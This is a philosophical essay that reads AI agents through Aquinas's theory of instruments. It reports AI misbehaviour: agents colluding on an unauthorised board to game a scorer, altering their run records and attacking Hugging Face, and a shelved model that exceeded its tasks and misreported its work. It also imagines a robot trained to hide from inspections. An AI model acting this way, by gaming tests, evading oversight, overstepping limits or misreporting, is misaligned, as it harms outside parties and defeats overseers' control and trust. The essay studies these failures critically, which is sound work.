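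If the blind horse is the right comparison, extra skill will not cure the fault. If a system can still find the file, adding the twelve months of 2025 to the tests only gives it a longer list to copy. Penalising detected cheating is more promising, but a procedure that strengthens whatever scores best will also strengthen cheating that nobody detects. METR finds it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Developers therefore cannot conclude that a model has no fault just because they see no misbehaviour.

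### Bricks, beds and instrumental goals

Writers on AI safety have long argued that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, gaining power and staying in operation, because these are useful for almost any goal. In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, Fourie asks whether such a goal is an accident that befalls a system or something that follows from how people constitute the system. He acknowledges that empirical evidence for these goals is limited, so his argument is mainly about how to classify them if they occur.

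Aquinas starts from Aristotle's contrast between causing something by nature and causing it by accident. Fire rises, and an acorn becomes an oak, because of what they are. An accidental result is different, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money and pays him. Each man had his reason for going, but neither went to meet the other.

Fourie places what artefacts do between these two. Nothing in the nature of wood directs it towards sleep, so a bed does not support a sleeper in the way that fire rises. But the support is not a coincidence either, because once a carpenter has decided to make something to sleep on, it must be stable, roughly level and of a suitable height. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity, meaning that something must be so if a certain end is to be achieved. For example, if there is to be a house, there must be bricks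 and beams.

According to Fourie, developers impose ends on an AI system in the same way, and those ends make certain things necessary whether or not anyone listed them. If training rewards long-term planning and the system operates where resources are limited, success can require acquiring resources even though no designer specified this. He calls this the structural reading. On his contingent reading, other behaviour that looks like an instrumental goal arises as the meeting in the market did, when training data, a user's request and the surrounding infrastructure combine in a way nobody intended. He thinks both can occur in advanced systems, and that developers should manage instrumental goals as features of such systems instead of expecting to remove them like bugs.

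Aquinas's texts suggest that the two readings overlap more than they appear to here. Fourie seems to treat what is accidental as coincidence. In Aquinas's example, drunkenness is accidental because the drinker wanted only the sweetness, yet it follows regularly. Resource-seeking that nobody asked for could likewise be accidental in relation to the developers' intention and still be entirely predictable from what they built. Proving that it follows from a system's structure would therefore not prove that anyone intended it.

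Drunkenness is a by-product of enjoying wine, whereas bricks are a means to a house. Aquinas's iron saw involves both a means and a by-product. The iron is hypothetically necessary, since a saw made of wool would be useless, and rust comes with the iron although no one has any use for it. An instrumental goal is like the iron, and the harm it does is like the rust. Suppose a software agent needs disk space to finish a long calculation and deletes somebody's photographs to make room. The calculation required the disk space but not the loss of the photographs, since an empty disk would have served just as well.

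The agent's case also shows that hypothetical necessity is weaker than it sounds. If there is to be a house, something must hold up the roof, but it can be stone or timber. Likewise, the calculation needed space somewhere, but not necessarily on that disk. Fourie's argument gives good reason to expect that a system with a demanding task will use some means that nobody listed, but much less reason to expect any particular one. Expecting the alarming ones, such as gaining power over people, would require a separate argument that they are easier or more reliable than the alternatives.

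Fourie's title calls instrumental goals "structural features to be managed and not failures to be eliminated". Aquinas would object to this contrast. A leg that is crooked from birth limps because of its structure, but the limp is still a failure because a leg ought to be straight. Aquinas says that harm from a constant defect is not a matter of chance, yet he still calls it the result of a defect. Fourie says he does not mean that people should accept harmful behaviour. But a tendency can belong to a system's structure and also be a fault, depending on what the system ought to do. Deleting photographs is a fault even when it is predictable, while using spare disk space is not.

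A tendency that follows from a structure can still be removed by changing the structure, as when surgeons straighten a leg. Fourie's claim is stronger if he means that developers cannot remove these tendencies one at a time while leaving the end and the surroundings as they are, because whatever the end requires will still be required. He suggests changing the structure, by limiting what a system can do or shortening the period over which it plans, so that gaining resources and keeping itself running become less necessary to its task. For example, an agent whose task ends in ten minutes has little need for disk space the next day.

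## Instruments that go on acting after the user lets go

Some software agents keep working for hours after their users stop watching. Aquinas's theory seems to leave no room for this, since an axe has the power to make a couch only while a carpenter swings it. If an agent is still working at midnight for a librarian who went home at six, either something of hers is still moving it or it has stopped being her instrument.

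Aquinas had already met this problem. He agreed with Aristotle that one body moves another by touching it, but both knew that a stone keeps flying after it leaves the hand. He also thought that an animal's seed goes on forming the young after it has left the father.

### The thrown stone

Aristotle taught that a stone, unlike an animal, cannot move itself, so something else must be moving a thrown stone for as long as it flies. *John Buridan and the Theory of Impetus*, which translates part of Buridan's fourteenth-century questions on the *Physics*, gives the two explanations that Aristotle considered. The first is that air rushes in behind the stone to prevent a vacuum and pushes it on. The second, which Aristotle seems to approve, is that the thrower sets the nearby air moving along with the stone. That air pushes the stone and the next portion of air, which does the same in turn, so the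 stone has many movers, one after another.

Aquinas accepted the second explanation in his commentary on the *Physics* and answered an obvious objection to it. If the air moves only because the hand moves it, the air should stop when the hand does, and the stone should drop. Aquinas replied that the thrower gives the air both motion and the ability to move something else, and that these need not end together. When the thrower stops, nothing moves the air any more, but the air still moves what is next to it. So Aquinas allowed that a thing without life or mind can go on acting after its mover has finished, provided it keeps an ability that the mover gave it.

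Buridan argued from everyday observations that air could not keep a thing moving after its mover lets go. A spinning top and a smith's wheel stay in one place, so they leave no gap for air to fill, yet they turn for a long time after the hand has gone. The wheel keeps turning even if someone shuts off the air around it with a cloth. A ship that men have hauled upstream keeps going when they stop pulling, and a sailor on deck feels the air in his face, not at his back. If air carried things along, it would also carry a feather further than a stone, but anyone can throw the stone further.

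Buridan proposed that the thrower impresses a moving force, called impetus, on the stone itself. The stone receives more impetus the faster it is thrown and the more matter it contains. Air resistance and the stone's weight gradually reduce the impetus until the weight overcomes it and the stone falls. Buridan took impetus to be a lasting quality, like the one he thought a magnet impresses on iron. He distinguished it from the stone's motion, since a motion cannot produce itself. He also suggested, while deferring to the theologians, that God gave the heavenly spheres an impetus at the creation that has never diminished because nothing resists it.

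The dispute still distinguishes two ways an instrument's action can end, even though modern physics has dropped the idea that a moving body needs something to keep it going. Aristotle held that the push weakens as it passes from one portion of air to the next, so the flight is bound to end, while Buridan held that the flight ends only because something opposes it. Someone who walks away from a running machine needs to know whether it will stop by itself or somebody will have to stop it.

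### The seed and the arrow

Aquinas argues in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), question 118 of the first part, that animals get their sensitive soul, the source of their power to perceive and feel, from their parents' seed and not directly from God. He reasons that lifeless things such as fire produce their like only by acting directly. Living things are more powerful, and a more powerful agent can act further away, as a hotter body heats things at a greater distance. An animal can therefore also produce its like through seed that leaves its body. The seed gets an active force from the father's soul, as an instrument gets its moving power from a principal agent.

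The biology is obsolete. Aquinas thought that the mother supplied only the material, and that the force resided in a kind of vapour that made semen frothy. But his explanation of how an instrument can work at a distance from its user doesn't depend on the vapour. An objector says that the father's soul is not in the seed, so it cannot produce another soul there. Aquinas agrees that the father's soul is not in the seed, and compares the seed to a carpenter's tools. A saw does not contain the form of the bed the carpenter is making, but it has a movement that leads towards that form.

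A saw loses this movement when the carpenter puts it down, but the seed keeps it after the father has gone. Aquinas addresses the difference in *De potentia* by comparing the seed to an arrow. An archer keeps moving his arrow as long as the force of his shot remains in it, and a father's soul keeps moving the seed in the same way. The mover and the instrument must be together when the motion starts, but not throughout it.

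Fritsche (2010) argues in *The biological precedents for medieval impetus theory and its Aristotelian character* that the theory of impetus, which historians have often treated as a break with Aristotle, probably grew out of this theory of the seed. Medieval Aristotelians already believed that a single force passed from the father into the seed and from there into the material that the mother supplied. This was unusual, since a fire that heats a stone causes a new heat in it rather than passing on its own. On Fritsche's account, someone then applied the same idea to projectiles. Giles of Rome, however, adopted Aquinas's theory of the seed without taking this step and still explained the motion of projectiles by the air.

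In another work that Fritsche cites, Aquinas says that a thrower's limited force carries a body to a definite distance, and a parent's force carries generation to a definite form. A stone therefore lands where its force gives out, whether or not the thrower was aiming there. The force in the seed, however, disappears when its work is done, once the young animal has a soul that begins to build up the rest of the body. Aquinas sees nothing strange in this, because an instrument's movement stops once the effect exists.

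If Aquinas is right about the arrow, the librarian's agent can still be her instrument at midnight, as long as something from her still directs it. But in his account of the seed, he doesn't explain what stops an instrument when the effect is impossible. A seed that cannot form an animal soon decays, and a stone that misses soon falls, but a computer program can go on looking for a file that does not exist until someone turns off the power.

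### Orders and errands

A servant sent for the doctor understands the order and works out the rest, so his master does not need to impress a force on him. If the bridge is down, he goes by the ford, and if the doctor is away, he may find another or come home to ask. He knows without being told not to drag the doctor out of bed. His errand ends when the doctor arrives, when he sees that no doctor can come, or when his master calls it off.

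How such an errand goes depends a good deal on what the servant is like. In the *Summa*, Aquinas considers an objection that human beings do not need habits to follow God's promptings, because whoever God moves is like an instrument, and only principal agents need habits. He replies that this holds for instruments that can only be acted on. Human beings also act, so they need habits that dispose them to act well when God moves them. The servant needs good habits for the same reason, and the vaguer his orders and the longer he is away, the more his conduct depends on those habits rather than on his master's words.

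In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton describe AI agents as systems that people give an end goal and some constraints, and that work out the sub-goals and means themselves. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination but could not specify every turn, and the taxi must avoid a collision without time to consult anyone. Chai and Railton point out that this autonomy makes the system useful but also risky, because it reduces human control.

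Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the better it can represent its surroundings, direct its resources towards goals, assign expected values to possible actions, choose between them, plan, learn when results differ from its expectations, and do all this without outside control. By this standard, a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room is a modest agent, and a drifting speck of dust is not an agent. Because none of these abilities requires a will, their account allows for something Aquinas did not discuss, a thing that takes orders in words and works out how to carry them out, but lacks the understanding and desire through which a servant obeys. The horse in Aquinas's account, which has appetite but no reason, responds to a rider but cannot take instructions for a journey.

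### The librarian's agent at midnight

The librarian has asked the agent to fill in the missing publishers in the catalogue entries for 400 old books. Her request goes to a language model with a list of actions it can take, such as searching the web or editing the catalogue. The model produces text that names an action. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to a running record, and the model processes the whole record to produce the next action. This continues until the model produces a message that the work is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

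Aristotle's explanation of the thrown stone, which Buridan was right to reject, describes this process well. The librarian gives the first push, and after that each step sets off the next. In Aristotle's account the push weakens as the air passes it along, but hers does not. At the 300th step the record still contains her request exactly as she typed it. If the request is 40 words long and each step adds 150 words, the record has grown to about 45,000 words, and her words make up less than a thousandth of it. The rest is the model's own earlier output and whatever it has found on websites. Some programs also summarise a long record to shorten it, which may remove her exact words.

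Training largely determines how much weight the agent gives those 40 words against the other 45,000. It also shapes whether an agent that finds no publisher for a book leaves the entry blank, stops to ask, or puts in a plausible name. The librarian's request supplies the end, but the agent's manner of pursuing it comes from training the developers did months before she typed anything. Their contribution is more like Buridan's lasting quality, or a servant's habits, than like a push.

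Like the seed, the agent should stop when its effect exists, which here means 400 entries with publishers. But suppose eleven of the books never had a publisher because a local printer made them for their authors. The agent then can't produce the effect the librarian described. She didn't tell it what to do in this case, so it stops only if its training disposes it to give up or if it reaches a limit. Developers have a good reason to train for persistence, since an agent that gave up at the first difficulty would be no use to her. With these eleven books, however, persistence could lead the agent to search all night or invent a publisher.

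The librarian's intention becomes harder to follow if the agent passes work to other agents. Aquinas considered chains of instruments, as in the sacraments, where God's power reaches the water through Christ's human nature. He says that a united instrument can lend its power to a separate one, as a hand does to a stick, and can do so better the more powerful it is. Unlike a stick, each agent in a chain that passes on work in words can revise what it was given, because it writes a new request.

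For example, the librarian has asked the agent not to email any publishers, because some of them have complained. The agent divides the list among four others without passing on this restriction. By morning one of the four has sent sixty emails, although it did everything its own instructions required. If each handover preserves a condition nine times out of ten, the condition survives five handovers about 59 per cent of the time and seven about 48 per cent. Unlike a thrown stone, which slows down as it flies, a chain of agents can keep working at full speed after it has lost the limits that the first user set.

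### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that it called highly persistent, on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work in isolation. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw could not be used to break in.

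*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

About 1,200 of the agents contacted one another on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat on the exercises. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent joined the attack quickly. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board were about the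 attack.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Many agents already had strong evidence that their exercises were impossible, so they needed a general way to get a pass, not a model answer. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any pass obtained in the wrong way. The investigators understand that OpenAI had set up no such check, so much of the agents' work went into getting around an obstacle that did not exist. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs. Wherever the investigators found reasoning about this, its purpose was to deceive the scorer, not people.

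One agent did much of the early coordination. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 runs at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent. Its share of the assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July as other agents took over the coordination of the attack, so the work no longer depended on it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others.

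On 12 July many runs ended at almost the same time, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why. They attribute the later fall in activity partly to this and partly to the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scorer. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the records support this.

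The evidence for the numbers is stronger than the evidence for the agents' aim. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs, far too much to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI models for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They inferred the aim mostly from the agents' messages and from the reasoning that the models write out before they act, which may not reveal everything that produced an action. Still, the agents' actions were consistent with their messages, since agents worked on fooling the scorer for days before any of them attacked Hugging Face.

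In a presentation at the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they went on to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The independent investigation did not cover either matter, or how training had produced the behaviour.

### A long throw, a bad order or a fire

Comparing the attack to a motion that carried too far explains why the agents did not stop, but not where they went. OpenAI set the agents going towards a pass, and those with impossible exercises kept going after the proper route had closed, because they could never reach the result that would have ended their motion. Their persistence came from earlier training and lasted as Buridan's impetus lasts where nothing resists it. But a stone that overshoots its target continues along the line the thrower gave it.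 OpenAI had asked each agent to complete its own exercise, so the agents that ruined theirs to help others were no longer following the line they had been given.

The attack might instead have resulted from a bad order, since OpenAI gave the agents impossible exercises and would probably have had less trouble if it had removed them. But a bad order usually causes harm because the servant misunderstands its limits, whereas these agents described the attack in their reasoning as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. The investigators say that the agents expected the board's research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". If similar boards appeared during training in May, this tendency to cooperate came before the July exercises, and clearer wording in July might not have removed it.

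A reader who commented on an essay by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence offered a simpler explanation, that the system may just be trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful ways to do that. This is Fourie's point about instrumental goals, that a demanding end makes certain means useful whether or not anyone listed them. The explanation accounts well for most of what happened on the board, but less well for the agents that gave up their own chance of a pass. To explain those agents, we have to add something like the inclination to help that the investigators describe.

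The attack is more like the smith's fire, whose heating belongs to the smith only insofar as he uses it, than like the stone or the servant. If the fire spreads to the roof while he is away, it burns the roof by the same power that heats the iron, but not as his instrument, because he is not using it for that. Likewise, the agents were OpenAI's instruments while they worked on their exercises. In the attack they used abilities that training had given them and that OpenAI wanted to measure, but nobody at OpenAI was using the agents against Hugging Face. The attack also fails Aquinas's test of likeness for effects that a user brings about through an instrument, because it does not resemble anything the testers had in mind.

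There are two ways a mindless instrument can keep acting after its user lets go. It can continue to act for her, as Aquinas thought the arrow and the seed do, and it is then still her instrument. It can also turn its powers to something she never used it for, as the fire does, and in that work it is not her instrument, even though she started it. An agent can pass from the first to the second in a single night without any signal to its user. The librarian's agent is still working for her when it searches for the eleven missing publishers at midnight. If it breaks into a publisher's private records at two in the morning, it is doing something she did not ask for, by means she did not give it.

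The comparison with fire fails at one point, because the agents can correctly state a limit and then cross it. In Aquinas's scheme, an axe or a fire cannot recognise a limit, and a servant who recognises a limit and crosses it does so by his will. If the agents have no will, they don't belong with the servant, but it also seems wrong to put them with things that cannot recognise a limit.

A Thomist could reply that the statement was not a recognition in his sense, but one of many pieces of text in a long record that could influence the next step. I find this reply plausible, and it puts the agents in the same class as the fire. But it means that telling an agent its limits is very different from telling a servant, who has a reason to respect a limit he understands, even if he decides not to. For an agent without a will, a stated limit has only as much influence on the next action as training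 has given to statements of that kind.

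## Whether something without a will can work against its user

Someone may class the agents that attacked Hugging Face with fire and still doubt that a mindless system could turn on the person who set its limits, because turning on someone sounds like an act of will. If that doubt is correct, AI systems can have unintended effects and keep running, but they cannot resist their users.

### From no mind to no opposition

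His reasoning might go like this:

1. An AI system has no intellect, so it has no will.
2. Whatever has no will has no aims.
3. Only something with aims can work against someone.
4. So an AI system cannot work against its user.

Thomists who write about AI usually deny that machines have an intellect. We can grant this, since the argument is worth testing only if they are right. In Aquinas's system, it follows that machines also have no will. In *Man's Ultimate End*, a question of the *Summa*, he says that the will's object is the good in general, and that a thing without reason cannot grasp anything general. A dog can want a particular bone, but only a person can want whatever is good for him and wonder whether the bone is part of it.

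The argument's first problem is in its second step. In the same question, Aquinas argues that every agent acts for an end, not only rational beings. He is answering an objector who says that nobody acts for an end he does not know, and that many things know nothing. Aquinas reasons that if an agent were not fixed on some effect, it would not do one thing rather than another. Fire heats whatever is near it and never cools it, so it must be fixed on heating. Aquinas calls this fixing an act of will in rational beings, and in other things a natural appetite, meaning an inclination without awareness.

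He makes the point even more plainly in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where he says that it makes no difference whether an agent knows its end. The target is the end of both the archer and the arrow's flight. In a note to CCEL's text of this chapter, the translator says that for physical things the claim means only that they work definitely and uniformly. A reader who rejects the rest of Aquinas's philosophy of nature can accept that much.

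### The archer's arrow and the falling stone

A defender of the argument can fall back on the example of the archer, which Aquinas also uses in the Fifth Way, the last of his arguments for the existence of God in the *Summa*. Weigel (2024) sets out its steps in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*. Natural bodies without intelligence nearly always act in the same way and get what is best for them, so they reach their ends by a tendency and not by chance. But a thing without intelligence tends to an end only if something intelligent directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. Aquinas concludes that some intelligent being directs all natural things, and that this is God.

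Whether or not the proof works, its second premise seems to help the defender. If a mindless thing has an end only because a mind gave it one, then any end an AI system has came from a mind. The defender can say that this mind is the user's, and that an end derived from the user's end can hardly conflict with it.

Weigel warns that the arrow example can mislead readers. Aquinas thinks the tendencies of natural things come from what they are, and are not merely imposed from outside as a tool's are. He distinguishes the two cases in *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, a question of *De veritate*. An archer drives his arrow without giving it any form that would make the direction its own. Aquinas calls such an inclination violent, meaning that the thing itself contributes nothing to the motion. A stone's inclination to fall is natural, because the heaviness God gave it belongs to the stone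 itself.

This difference matters to anyone who uses the thing. When a boy throws a stone straight up, its weight brings it back down whatever he wants. An arrow also has weight, so an archer has to aim above a distant target. In both cases an inclination that the user did not give the object works against the motion he gave it, and no mind is needed to explain this.

A trained system is more like the stone here than the arrow. It has its dispositions before the user types anything and keeps them after he has gone. A request may conflict with those dispositions, and the outcome then depends on which has more influence.

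### An end that nobody chose

The defender can still reasonably ask whose end a disposition serves if no archer chose it. In *De veritate*, Aquinas says that whatever is inclined by another tends to what that other intends. If this applies to trained systems, all their tendencies carry out the purposes of the people who trained them. A system might then work against its user, but the opposition would come from the developer.

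A tool with no aims of its own can still work against its user by serving someone else's. Suppose a company designs a video app to keep people watching, and a man who has to be up at six finds that it starts another film each time he is about to put his phone down. The app works against him because it serves the company's aim of keeping him watching. Although he is using the app, he is not its principal cause in this respect. The argument that a tool is safe because it is mindless does not account for this possibility.

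The rule does not cover tendencies that developers never intended, such as GPT-4o's tendency to say that AI should enslave humans after it was fine-tuned on insecure code. Aquinas applied the rule to God, who gives things exactly the inclinations he intends, but human makers often fail to do this.

A Thomist might still trace such a tendency to God, because Aquinas holds that everything without reason moves towards its particular end under God's will, much as the functions of a city depend on the commands of its ruler. But the same is true of a fire that burns down a house, and that does not make the fire the owner's instrument.

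In *Of God and His Creatures*, an abridged translation of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas also names a nearer source, the natural causes that gave bodies their forms. For an AI system, the equivalent would be the training procedure, which has no purposes of its own to pass on.

The last possibility is that something without a will has no end at all. Weigel notes that William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century Franciscan philosopher, held that explanations by purpose do not apply to natural things without intelligence. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* is more open to the language of purpose, since it takes words such as "pursuit", when applied to an AI system, to describe how the system functions.

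This choice matters little to a user. Nobody chose the tendency, so it is nobody's end in the way the target is the archer's. It is the system's end only in the sense that the system's own form reliably produces one result rather than another.

### Removing what is in the way

A tendency to produce one result does not by itself amount to a tendency to oppose anyone. Aquinas connects the two in *De veritate*, where he explains why things that seek the good also seek peace. Peace, he says, involves the removal of obstacles, and whoever desires a thing desires, by that very fact, the removal of obstacles to it. He applies this to all things, including those without knowledge.

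In question 81 of the first part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that fire, which has no mind, has a natural inclination both to rise to the place that suits it and to "resist whatever destroys or hinders its action". We no longer think that fire has a proper place or resists being put out, but some machines do behave as Aquinas thought fire did. Suppose a woman sets her thermostat to 20 degrees in the morning. In the evening she feels hot and opens a window, the temperature drops, and the thermostat turns the heating up. Her earlier instruction now works against what she is trying to do.

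A user can turn the dial on her tool. A tool that resists correction would have to get in her way when she tried, and training can produce such a tool without anyone having thought of it. Suppose a warehouse trains a robot that moves 100 parcels an hour, and scores it on the number it moves in an eight-hour shift. On half of the days, a supervisor calls it in after four hours for an inspection that lasts until the shift ends. If the robot comes when she calls, it moves 800 parcels on an ordinary day and 400 on an inspection day, an average of 600.

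During training the robot tries many routes, and on some of them it happens to be behind a high rack, where the call can't reach it, at the time of the inspection. With this detour it moves 780 parcels every day, 20 fewer than it would without the detour. Training reinforces the routes that score best, and after enough shifts the robot regularly goes behind the rack at the fourth hour. If the supervisor starts calling an hour earlier, further training will tend to make the robot go behind the rack earlier too.

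The robot in this story needs no idea of a supervisor, an inspection or itself. It still meets the definition of resistance that applies to horses and servants, because it defeats the user's attempts to direct it, and better training makes it more effective at doing so.

Resistance is not inevitable. If going behind the rack reduced the robot's output by 250 parcels, to 550 a day, training would favour coming when called. The company could also credit the robot with the 400 parcels it would have moved during each inspection. Coming when called would then score 800, against 780 for hiding. This remedy is easy, but someone has to know that it is needed, and a supervisor who sees 780 parcels on the daily report may be pleased and not notice the problem.

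### The hand, the heart and the appetites

The human body is another test case for the argument's third step, that only something with aims can work against someone. Aquinas thought that a person's limbs, organs and emotions are in some sense instruments of the soul, and none of them has a will of its own.

Even someone who has a will does many things without using it. In *Man's Ultimate End*, an objector mentions a man who strokes his beard while thinking hard about something else. Aquinas agrees that the man does this without deliberating, and does not call it a human action in the proper sense. The man could stop stroking his beard if he noticed, but other movements continue even after he notices them.

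In New Advent's *The acts commanded by the will*, Aquinas explains that reason commands by way of awareness, so it can command only what responds to awareness. Digestion and growth come from a natural appetite that does not, so reason cannot command them. The same is true of the heart and the sexual organs. Augustine complained that the sexual organs sometimes move when their owner doesn't want them to and sometimes fail to move when he does. He thought that part of the body rebelled against the soul as a punishment for mankind's rebellion against God.

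Aquinas accepts Augustine's explanation and adds a physical one from Aristotle. What a person sees or imagines stirs the heart and the sexual organs, but their movement also depends on changes of heat and cold in the body, which reason does not control. Aquinas says each organ is like a separate animal because it is a source of life.

The sexual organs are the more useful comparison for a language model. A person's thoughts affect these organs, but not as orders, and a thought meant to calm them may arouse them. Likewise, a user's words always affect what a language model does next, but not necessarily in the way an instruction is supposed to.

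Aquinas's best-known treatment of inner disobedience is in question 81, where he answers an objector who says that whatever obeys a thing cannot resist it. He borrows the distinction between despotic and political rule from Aristotle's *Politics*. A master rules slaves despotically, and they have no right to resist because they have nothing of their own. A ruler governs free subjects politically, and they have "something of their own" by which they can resist his commands. The soul rules the hand and foot despotically, since they move at once when it wants them to, but reason rules anger and desire politically.

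In Aquinas's account, reason can move the appetites, but so can the senses and the imagination. A man who has resolved to lose weight walks past a bakery, and the smell of bread makes him want what his reason has forbidden. Aquinas compares the appetites to free subjects, but unlike those subjects they have no will. So a thing without a will can resist its ruler if something other than the ruler can also move it.

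An axe falls under despotic rule. In *Of The Subject Of Sin*, another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas compares the limbs to a slave who is moved by his master and moves no one else, and contrasts them with the appetites, which "both act and are acted upon". An AI agent working through a long task is more like the appetites. The user's request moves it, but so do its dispositions from training and the text it reads along the way.

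Aquinas's remarks about governing anger might help people who have to govern such a thing. He says that general considerations can calm anger, and that reason could have prevented many sudden movements of appetite if it had foreseen them. But reason cannot remove by command the bodily condition that existed beforehand, because that condition comes either from nature or from an earlier movement that cannot stop at once. Similarly, a user can word a request carefully, and developers can test for trouble and retrain the system, but nothing the user types will immediately undo its training.

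The fault can also lie with whoever gives the orders. Augustine was puzzled that the mind can command itself to will something and yet not will it. Aquinas answers that the mind commands imperfectly because opposite motives pull it both ways. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because of its behaviour in internal tests. It went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

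Developers who reward a system for persistence but also want restraint are somewhat like Augustine's divided mind, because they want things that can conflict. A system that goes beyond its authorised task is continuing too far rather than resisting its user. A false report of what it did is closer to resistance, whether or not there was any intent to deceive, because the user cannot correct what he does not know about.

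### Where the comparison with the body fails

Anger and desire follow perception. In Aquinas's example, a sheep flees because it sees a wolf and senses an enemy. A Thomist who denies that machines perceive anything can fairly say that anger and desire show only that resistance does not need reason or will, and that it may still need some kind of awareness. He would then have to explain the heart, which beats regardless of the will and without awareness.

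A larger difference is that the heart, the appetites and the hand belong to one living body. Aquinas holds that the parts of a thing exist for the sake of the whole. The heart, for example, is not under the will's control, which protects a person from stopping it through a moment's carelessness. He calls even anger the champion of desire, because it rises against whatever threatens the things an animal needs. When these parts disobey reason, they still generally tend to keep the person alive.

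The parts of a living body can work against its reason even though a common life ties their tendencies to its good. The warehouse robot is not a part of its supervisor and shares no such life with her. Its tendencies came from a score, so less keeps it from working against her, and she has more reason to worry about it than about her own body.

The thermostat, the robot and the heart show that the word "aims" has two meanings in the argument. If an aim is an end that someone knows and wills, things without a will have no aims, but they can still work against people. If an aim is any settled tendency towards a result, opposition may well require one, but things without a will can have it. The argument's second and third steps depend on different meanings.

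A system without a will cannot hate its user, resent its work or want power for the pleasure of having it, so fears of that kind would be misplaced. But a user can still lose control of a system that has none of these motives.

### What calling AI a tool is good for

Pope Leo XIV has said that AI is "above all else a tool". Reilly (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, published in the Catholic magazine *New Oxford Review*, interprets this as a way to counter exaggerated claims about the intelligence, personality and agency of machines, and to remind people that they are morally responsible for designing and using them properly. Davison likewise argues for treating machine learning as an instrumental cause, with human beings as the principal cause.

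The robot behind the rack shows the value of this way of thinking. A manager who believed the robot had a will might wonder what it wanted or blame it for disloyalty, whereas one who regarded it as a tool would ask who had chosen the score and soon find the missing 400 parcels. He would also be less inclined to defer to a fluent system as though it had thought the matter over. The Lyceum Institute, which held a seminar on technology based partly on Aquinas, makes a related point in its *Consensus on Artificial Intelligence*. Its members are very sceptical of claims that intelligence "emerges" from AI systems, because people often appeal to emergence where they have no explanation. The robot's behaviour can be explained by a score and a procedure alone.

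None of these benefits depends on the idea that a tool cannot resist. The closest thing to that idea is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark, quoted by Reilly, that artificial intelligence is "a tool, not a threat". Reilly objects that this assumes, without justification, that no tool is a threat. Reilly is right, since a power saw is a tool and can kick back at its user.

### Critics who think "tool" says too little

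Reilly's main complaint is that executives and engineers can avoid moral judgment of what they have made by describing AI as just a tool. People seldom call a hammer good or bad, because its user controls it, and the description implies that AI is neutral in the same way. The dangers he names at the start of his article are lost skills, bored or displaced workers, and evaded blame. Catholic World Report's *Instrumentality in Sin and Silicon* argues that the problem lies in the user's character, because AI strongly encourages a vice-like habit of submitting to the logic of means and ends. On this account, the harm goes beyond the bad use of digital tools.

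Members of the Lyceum Institute think the deepest danger is that human agency is gradually absorbed. They reject both extremes, the neutral instrument and the "autonomous super-agent". A hospital or a bank may go on naming its own ends, but the automated means increasingly determine what happens, often without anyone clearly responsible. They also describe individuals who set their own goals and then hand over more and more daily decisions to a system for the promised efficiency.

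This is a loss of control, but a different kind from resistance. If control includes the ability to choose and revise one's goals, as Chin and colleagues hold, then someone who has stopped forming goals has lost control even of a system that does everything he asks. The Institute does not discuss a system that works against its user. Its remedies, such as virtue and keeping some decisions free of automation, would do little about the robot, but they would help ensure that someone was paying attention to it.

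Other writers do mention machines that people cannot control. Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* denies that an algorithm can have the breath of life, and in the same passage warns against building "uncontrollable systems" and setting up a "lifeless authority". It calls it a moral imperative that AI remain a tool and never become a master. That would be an odd thing to insist on if lifeless things could only ever be tools.

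Luis Francisco Hernandez Sanchez goes furthest in a short essay in Oikonomia (2025). Using Aquinas's distinction between principal and instrumental causes, he says that human beings are the principal efficient cause of the common good, and that AI may be an instrumental cause of it "in the best scenario" and an obstacle to human agency in the worst. He therefore treats being an instrument as a role that a system may or may not fill, which agrees with Aquinas's view that a thing is an instrument only while someone uses it as one.

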